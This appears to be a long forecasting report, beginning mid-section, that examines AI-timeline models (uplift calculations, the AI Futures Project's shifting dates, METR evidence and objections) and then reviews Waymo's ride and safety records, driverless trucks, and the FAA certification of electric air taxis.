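The model then calculates how AI progress speeds up further progress. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments until it runs short of computers. After that, progress depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the December version, with Lifland's settings, taste alone was usually not enough for runaway progress. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster.

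### The uplift calculation

The simplest version of the uplift method fits in one line. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. If uplift is u today, has to reach U, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait in months is

T = d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

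Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with lower starting points and a faster doubling time.

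| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 5 months | Date if doubling takes 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.25 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 6.57 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.04 | 8.89 | April 2030 | March 2029 |

The two lower starting points are the ends of the range from METR's follow-up trial with programmers. If the true uplift was 1.2, programmers were getting a fifth of the benefit Kokotajlo assumed, but the date moves by only a year.

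A longer doubling time would delay the forecast date more, and there is little evidence for the doubling time used. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. This estimate was raised to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo raised it again to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of ten months, the same calculation would give early 2030.

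The paper accepts that staff probably exaggerate the benefit, but argues that if they always exaggerate by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still right. The arithmetic is correct, but the two surveys differed. The 2025 figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 2026 figure is a geometric mean. People may also exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive.

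In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI automates more of the work. This helps explain why Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three anchors gave similar dates, but this is only mildly encouraging because the same person chose the settings for all three. The forecasters named by AI Futures Project tried not to look at the results before choosing settings, but concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple model's answer before choosing settings for uplift.

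### How the authors' dates moved

*AI 2027*'s authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. Many readers took it to mean that they expected AGI in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. By January 2026, these had moved later, to December 2030 and January 2035 respectively.

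New evidence explains only part of that delay. With Lifland's settings, the December model put the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, almost five years later than the old model had. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in computing and staff, limits on computing for experiments, and revised settings, mainly for time horizons, each added about a year. A critic who writes under the name titotal had already found faults in the old model, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of the criticisms helped the team build the new one.

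After that the dates for the Automated Coder came forward again.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR's new task set and newer models showed faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This second change rests on one person's impression of a single model, and it alone makes the forecast about six months earlier if the doubling time stays constant.

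The forecasters also disagree widely about late dates, which their medians don't show. In August, Kokotajlo put a 90% chance on an Automated Coder by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's equivalent date was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

### Grading AI 2027

The authors also compare their old story's predictions with events, estimate how fast real progress is relative to the story, and adjust the remaining dates to match. They put the pace at about 65% of the story's in April 2026 and at 70–90% in August. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

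The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted value at the time. One of the story's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. The authors accept that uplift was behind schedule, partly because they now think it was lower at the start of the story than they had assumed. This matters more than most of the other misses because uplift drives the feedback in their model. They also concede that, contrary to the story, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

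### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts much more sharply in November 2026. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. It also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The authors took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8. That is a much larger gain than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. They estimated that it put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

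In August, their model had rated this as very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, it put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. The authors looked for the flaw in the model but reached no firm conclusion, then estimated the date again in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
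| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method explains why a single report could move the forecast so far. The model runs many simulations with different settings, and the authors discarded those that did not match the new figure. In the few that remained, AI improves itself unusually quickly, so they reached the next milestone early. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

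This filter treats 1.7 almost as a measurement, but METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3. If the truth was 1.3, AI's share would be a speed-up of about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. When a noisy estimate matches an outcome that a forecaster gave a 4% chance, it is usually sensible to settle somewhere between the estimate and the old view. Some movement towards earlier dates was justified, but February 2027 is too early to use as a central forecast.

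### Objections to a 2027 date

Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, wrote the most detailed reply. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that much of the acceleration may come from more computing power rather than from AI's help. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has an incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that power relative to its trend multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

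Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports, which averaged a 12-fold uplift by October. Tadepalli had needed an uplift of about sevenfold to explain most of the acceleration. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

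The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 is itself a useful research assistant and the question did not ask about working without any AI. The figure also concerns a different company. Still, it is better evidence than Anthropic's poll, in which staff answered with emoji, because respondents to the OpenAI question had to say what they would give up.

Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24 and 1.1, gives about 1.4. This is near the bottom of METR's range and matches the estimate of acceleration that includes other companies' models, but it is well below the doubling that METR thought most likely at Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than 1.3, so the disagreement is partly about whether progress doubled.

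A separate objection is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to general-purpose AI. METR's report on how AI contributes to AI research contains no evidence that an AI that excels at research could quickly build a system that also outperforms top lawyers and doctors. That might require data from those fields that nobody has collected. The AI Futures Project describes its own modelling of the step from research skills to general skills as very rough. Lifland expects this step to be faster than the model suggests, because AI could also help design and make chips and automate other parts of the economy. The step matters more to a forecast of AGI than the exact date of an Automated Coder, but it has the least data behind it.

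Outside the project, people who take early dates seriously still disagree. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the change of direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam calculates that the curve in *AI 2027* is more than a hundred times too high compared with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, though *AI 2027* had expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. Cotra finds the METR evidence alarming but agrees with sceptics that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

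The best argument for a 2027 date is that it does not depend on runaway feedback. A straight-line extension of research taste, which assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, still gives 2027. The date also does not depend on the staff polls, which alone give the latest date in the table. But the methods are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's recent record. If that record reflects one company catching up, or a burst of spending on computers, most of the dates will be too early.

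The authors say that nobody should trust their model completely and that many of its settings are guesses. They defend it by arguing that experts disagree, and that a model at least lets critics see the guesses and change them. This is a fair defence, since Tadepalli was able to make specific objections because Greenblatt's and the project's assumptions were public.

### What the dates leave out

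The model assumes that the supply of useful training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates later, especially if companies cannot rely on AI-generated data. Halstead worries that AI's unreliable reasoning, or its failure to do what its users intend, could hold back automation even as its technical skill grows. For reasons like these, in August Halstead cut the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

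All of the project's recent dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project did not make this clear until August 2026, and some of its forecasters had been assuming it without saying so. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The project's dates are therefore not directly comparable with the expert panel's median of 2050, which is for AGI's actual arrival. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose. The people who made the 2027 forecast also want a pause, which would remove the conditions that forecast depends on.

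## The operating record of driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless cars are in one respect easier to forecast than AGI, because companies and regulators already count rides, cars and crashes. Waymo has the fullest record. Its growth looked exponential from 2024 until early 2026, then fell well short of that trend.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. This tenfold growth over 22 months means rides doubled every 6.6 months on average. At that rate, Waymo would reach a million rides a week in October 2026. The Miami Herald reported in May that the company was aiming for a million by the end of the year.

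The latest national figure for Waymo's weekly paid rides has barely changed since March. In November, wallstreet-online's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026) still put it at more than 500,000. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, left the weekly number out of its results calls in July and October. The service infers from the growth in cars and mileage that the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000.

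In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) gives a much higher estimate, equivalent to about 920,000 rides a week. Herger attributes 1.4 million rides a month to the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars, and scales up from that share. But all of California recorded roughly 1.4 million rides in April. The state has at least 2,100 of the 3,800 cars on Herger's list, and scaling up from that share gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week.

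As another check on the national total, state data show that Waymo provided 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up from 330,000 in April. If California's share of Waymo's national rides has not changed since the spring, the national total was about 540,000 a week. If the state's share of rides matches its share of cars, the total was about 650,000. A figure of around 600,000 fits all of this reasonably well.

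| Period | Paid rides a week | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 50,000 to 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
| March to September 2026 | 500,000 to about 600,000 (estimate) | about 23 months |

Growth was therefore slowing well before the troubles of 2026, though the 6.6-month average did not show it. At the pace of the 11 months to March 2026, Waymo would reach a million rides a week in February 2027. At the pace since then, it would get there in early 2028, although that pace includes a summer when its cars mostly stayed off freeways.

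The fleet has grown more steadily. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in December 2025. Its recalls covered 3,871 cars in June, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and 4,488 in November, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalls cover every car with the faulty software, including any in testing or repair, which may be why other reports put the fleet on the road at about 4,000.

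Waymo has far more ambitious targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. It added about 120 cars a month between the June and November recalls, and would have to add nearly 1,200 a month to reach 20,000 on time. Money is probably not the obstacle for now. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), although the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

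### What the California filings show

The most detailed figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires robotaxi companies to report every quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filing for the third quarter of 2026. September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, 50% more than a year earlier. But the quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3% lower than the second quarter's, because July and August averaged only about 288,000 rides a week, 13% below April's level.

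Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and gradually let them back from the end of July. Hubbard thinks this explains the dip, and the timing fits. The average ride also grew from 3.93 miles to 4.25 as the freeways reopened, but Hubbard suspects that a larger service area and airport trips contributed too.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 18% more than in the second quarter, although they gave fewer rides. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. That works out to 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from about 2.8.

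The rise reversed years of slow improvement. Abdelhalim (2026) calculated in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that Waymo's cars carried a passenger for 36% of their miles when commercial service began in August 2023, and for 55–57% from mid-2025. Uber and Lyft drivers are not obviously better, since research cited by Abdelhalim found that they drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger.

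Hubbard suggests that the cars may be empty because Waymo was preparing new areas, or because they were badly spread out while the freeways were only partly open, and either problem should pass. The fleet may instead have outgrown demand, in which case adding cars would not increase rides proportionally. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* provide some evidence for this, showing that Waymo met 95.5% of ride requests in the last quarter of 2025. But people put off by the price or the wait may never have made a request, and a cheaper service could still attract them.

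Cars are already fairly busy. In September, cars in California provided an average of at most about 24 rides a day each. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 6,000 cars, fewer than Waymo hoped to have by the end of 2026.

Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides and 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, so an empty car needs about as much help as a full one. If the rate stays flat, the remote workload will grow as fast as mileage, which will affect the cost of providing a ride.

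Waymo's reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published comparable data. The state counts any contact, however minor, so most of these collisions were much less serious than the crashes that injure people.

The filings lack much of what a forecaster would want. Companies have persuaded the regulator to redact large parts of them, including the number of trips in each neighbourhood. Waymo's reported area grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in one quarter after a new permit, but customers could not necessarily get a ride in all of them. The count of remote-assistance stops does not show how long each one lasted or how many staff are needed to handle them. The filings cover only one state, where Waymo has operated for years, so they are a poor guide to how quickly service is growing in new cities.

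### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo staff first drive the streets to map them, then supervise tests of the automated system from behind the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The permission Waymo then needs varies by state. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether cars may drive without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

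Public service usually begins in a small part of the city, sometimes with a waiting list. Lifting these limits can add many rides. Abdelhalim found that California rides grew by as much as 50% in a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco. Waymo had spread its cars unevenly by September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Herger.

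| Area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to just over 60 |

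Waymo's three largest areas have about two-thirds of its cars. It went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities in October, but weekly rides rose only from 400,000 to perhaps 600,000, so counting cities overstates its growth. Its next foreign cities are London and Tokyo, and it plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

Waymo began offering customers freeway trips in November 2025, more than two years after paid driverless rides began in San Francisco, and by the following autumn it offered them in only five areas. Airport service depends on freeways because ordinary streets are slow, though a robotaxi can use them to reach San Francisco airport. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called airport trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock," as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*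 (2026).

### How incidents stop growth

All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so an unusual event can affect hundreds of them at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, but their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff. Waymo paused service in the area. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would ask for confirmation less often. Brooks points out that this also removes a safety check.

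The problem with freeway closures has been harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six cases in which its cars failed to recognise them. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or did not recognise the construction zone. After more incidents in May, Waymo stopped freeway rides. It recalled the fleet in June and resumed freeway rides in late July.

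On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides in every other state. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the fault, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November but was still working on the remedy, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

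Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but the faults have limited the service twice in a year. Waymo can quickly send new software to its whole fleet, but finding out whether it works takes much longer because the cars have to encounter enough of the rare situations that caused the faults.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA has counted happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a remote worker wrongly told the car that no children were present. NHTSA opened a query into the fix on 9 November 2026. Waymo says it has received no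 citations since March, and the investigation has not restricted its service so far.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first US company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. In its worst accident, in October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open with regulators about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars that month (Hull and Welch, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, 2023). General Motors halted operations nationwide and closed the business in December 2024. Extrapolating from Cruise's rides in September 2023 would not have predicted this. Waymo is much larger and has usually restricted its own operations before regulators made it do so, but it provides most US robotaxi rides, so a similar accident could set back the whole market.

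### Crash rates compared with human drivers

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary streets. The best independent study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers. It used 736 crash reports that operators filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies must report even trivial contacts, which human drivers often don't report, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes serious enough for a police report.

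IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of the type studied in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the cars had driven few miles there. Because there were only 64 crashes, the overall reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone.

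Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had about three of these, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this work, covering 7.1 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

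The size of the reduction depends on the estimate of the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the police figures to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and its resulting benchmark for San Francisco is nearly three times the one for Los Angeles. This partly explains why Waymo finds a 90% reduction in San Francisco where IIHS found 35%, but Waymo counted injury crashes and IIHS counted a wider set.

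Driverless cars also look safer in the comparison because some are empty and have no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 44% of those with someone aboard caused an injury, compared with 28% of the whole group. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 82% reduction would fall to about 72% with someone always aboard. This adjustment is rough because cars with passengers drive at different times and on different routes. Avoiding injuries because cars are empty still benefits the public, but it is not evidence of better driving.

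Insurance claims provide a way to check safety without relying on crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for damage and injuries to others. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises an early version, which found 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for driverless cars and 3.26 for human drivers in the same postcodes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later version covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which someone blames the insured car, so the comparison favours a cautious driver that other people run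 into.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have had the most trouble. 271 million miles is also too few to measure the death rate reliably, since US drivers average only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. Crash rates leave out incidents in which cars block fire engines or pass a school bus without hitting anyone, which are among the main reasons regulators have intervened.

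The results do not carry over to other companies either. In Jang's data for 2021–2024, 455 of the 456 crashes that operators recorded as having no driver at all involved Waymo. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so companies do not all use "driverless" the same way in their reports.

### Other robotaxi companies

Brooks judged in January 2026 that Amazon's Zoox was "a very distant, but operational, second place" among driverless taxi services in the United States. Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The service opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco that November. Rides were free at first because the vehicle's design needed a federal exemption for paid service.

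Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat, which made it more a test than a robotaxi service. Brooks dismissed it as a "facade" and expected it never to become a real service. Later in January, Tesla began offering some Austin rides with no employee aboard, so his judgement may prove too harsh, but in May the Miami Herald still described Tesla and Zoox as well short of Waymo's scale.

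Uber is paying to enter the robotaxi business and does not make its own driving system. It plans to have 700 robotaxis from various partners by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027, about half of them in the United States. Its exclusive arrangement to offer Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta will end in January 2028.

China has the only fleets comparable to Waymo's. Pony.ai has 2,768 cars, about 60% of Waymo's total. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of more than 250,000 a week that October, roughly the level Waymo had reached in April. WeRide began driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 and had about 1,000 robotaxis worldwide in January 2026. Fleet totals like these can include cars in testing or with staff aboard, and none of the three companies publishes anything as detailed as the California filings, so it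 is hard to tell how much of a Chinese fleet is carrying passengers on a given day.

### Trucks

Driverless trucks are several years behind driverless taxis. Nearly all of their driving is on freeways, and a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a collision. A mistake in a construction zone that would be minor for a robotaxi could kill road workers if a truck made it. Trucking should be easier in other ways, because a truck can shuttle between two depots on a single well-mapped route and has no passengers to pick up.

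Aurora, the best-known US developer of self-driving trucks, started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked it to. Aurora said this observer did not drive and that the system did not need one, but a truck with an employee in the cab saves no labour and does not count as operating without a driver aboard. Aurora had three trucks operating this way in mid-2025, and by that October they had covered about 100,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in a few hours.

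Kodiak, a rival, removed the driver by starting on simpler routes. Since early 2025 its trucks have hauled sand commercially, with nobody aboard, for an oilfield company in west Texas, mostly on private roads with little other traffic. This service provides little evidence about how soon driverless trucks will be common on public freeways.

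## The certification and flight record of electric vertical aircraft

Unlike Waymo, air taxi makers have no paid rides to count, so forecasters look at each aircraft's progress through certification and how much it has flown. So far, both measures have made the start of service look closer than it was.

### How the FAA approves a design

The FAA has no set of safety standards for winged eVTOLs like the one a new airliner must meet, and it decided not to write one. Instead, it certifies them as a special class, with requirements suited to the design, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA issues final rule for pilot training and certification of powered-lift aircraft*.

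Certification starts with a list of safety requirements that the aircraft must meet, called the certification basis. Until July 2025, the FAA published this list separately for each project and invited public comment. It finalised Archer's in May 2024. According to MundoGEO's *FAA releases guidance for certification of powered-lift aircraft* (2025), new guidance contains standard requirements, and the FAA can skip the publication step for designs that fit them. This helps newcomers more than Joby or Archer, which had already passed that step.

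The maker and the FAA then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the maker will prove that the aircraft meets each requirement. If the aircraft has to keep flying after a motor fails, for example, the proof might combine calculations, bench tests and flights with one motor switched off. Hilotin's *eVTOL aircraft, aka air taxis, face delays in the US* calls this agreement a key bottleneck that no leading US maker had passed by early 2026. That seems out of date for Archer at least, because Gulf News' *Air taxis* (2026) reports that the FAA accepted Archer's means of compliance in January.

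The certification plans come next and set out the tests and analysis for each part of the aircraft. They allow testing "for credit", which means the results count toward certification. For-credit tests follow an FAA-approved plan and use parts that match the final design.

These tests begin with components and end with Type Inspection Authorization (TIA), which allows the FAA's own pilots to fly the whole aircraft. Building an aircraft for TIA is slow. Joby (2025) told investors that an FAA-designated engineer must approve the design of each relevant part, and an inspector must then sign off the finished part. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, a certification board finally checks that the aircraft has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

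Companies number the certification steps differently. Joby counts five stages, with most component and system tests in the fourth and TIA flights in the fifth. Archer counts four phases, with all the testing that counts toward certification in the last. When Archer finished its third phase in May 2026, it had reached roughly the start of Joby's fourth stage.

### Approvals for production, operators and pilots

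The type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build the aircraft for sale. The company that flies passengers needs an air carrier certificate, usually under Part 135, the federal rules for charter and on-demand flights. Joby and Archer already hold air carrier certificates for conventional aircraft but would have to add their eVTOLs to them.

Pilots need a qualification to fly powered-lift aircraft. The FAA's powered-lift rules took effect in January 2025 and allow training in an aircraft with one set of controls, whereas older rules required separate sets for the student and instructor. This matters for aircraft like Joby's, which has one pilot seat and four passenger seats.

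Much of this work can overlap. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2005), an order to its staff, calls for concurrent work on design and production approvals. A maker can also test one system while still negotiating how to test another. In November 2024, Archer was working on phase four before it had finished phase three, and Joby has started stage five with part of stage four still to do. But FAA pilots cannot begin TIA flights without an aircraft that matches the design, and the FAA cannot issue a certificate while any requirement remains open, so the certification date depends on the slowest item.

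Hilotin reports that Kalea Texeira, who manages a training program at the FAA, argued in early 2026 that the aircraft themselves work and that pilot training, operator approvals, landing sites and energy supply are holding up service. This describes Joby better than Archer, which has not yet completed a full vertical flight with a pilot aboard its aircraft.

### Where the makers stand

The table gives the position of six Western makers in late 2026.

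| Maker | Aircraft | Progress | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joby | S4, one pilot and four passengers | Most of stage four finished; some stage five work done | FAA pilots train, then begin TIA flights |
| Archer | Midnight, piloted | Phase three of four finished | First piloted transition to forward flight |
| Beta | A250, piloted | Piloted transitions in a demonstrator | Certify a runway version first |
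| Wisk | Generation 6, pilotless | First flight in December 2025 | More flight tests, probably under Archer's ownership |
| Eve | Piloted at first | 73 prototype flights, none of which count | Fly an aircraft whose tests will count, in late 2027 |
| Vertical Aerospace | VX4, piloted | In certification with British and European regulators | Continue tests, planned to run through 2028 |

Joby is the closest of these to a US type certificate. At the end of October 2026, it said it had completed 83% of its stage-four work and the FAA had completed 78% of its own, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). Joby says stage five is 25% complete, according to *Joby Aviation Aktie*, a German article for investors. Joby's first aircraft built for TIA began flying around March 2026, and the company now has 17 aircraft in production.

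Archer's position is less clear. CAPA's *Archer Aviation to commence eVTOL passenger flights in 2026* (2026) reported that in March Archer hoped to finish agreeing its certification plans "in the coming quarters" and to start TIA work in 2026. In May, Gulf News' *Air taxi takes off* (2026) implied that the FAA had already issued TIA, but also described it as a step still to come. TIA was almost certainly still to come, since in November Archer had still not made a piloted transition. An analyst at the investment bank Needham saw "minimal technical progress with the FAA" that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *ACHR Stock In Spotlight After Price Target Cuts*.

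A winged air taxi has to switch from propeller lift to wing lift on every trip, and back again to land. Joby first made this transition with a pilot in April 2025. Warwick notes in *FAA Streamlines eVTOL Certification With New Advisory Circular* that Beta has also done it, with a demonstrator version of the A250.

Beta is nevertheless seeking approval first for the CX300, an electric airplane that takes off from a runway. The A250 is a version of it with four lift propellers added. Certifying the CX300 first should let Beta sell aircraft and gain certification experience before it has to prove vertical flight to the FAA. A certificate for the CX300 would be an important step for electric aviation, but forecasters should not count it as the first eVTOL certificate.

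### The delay to 2027

In July 2026, Joby still said it was on track for commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*, 2026). In its results on 4 November, it postponed them to 2027, although its latest filing with the US financial regulator still listed 2026 (AIN, *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027*, 2026).

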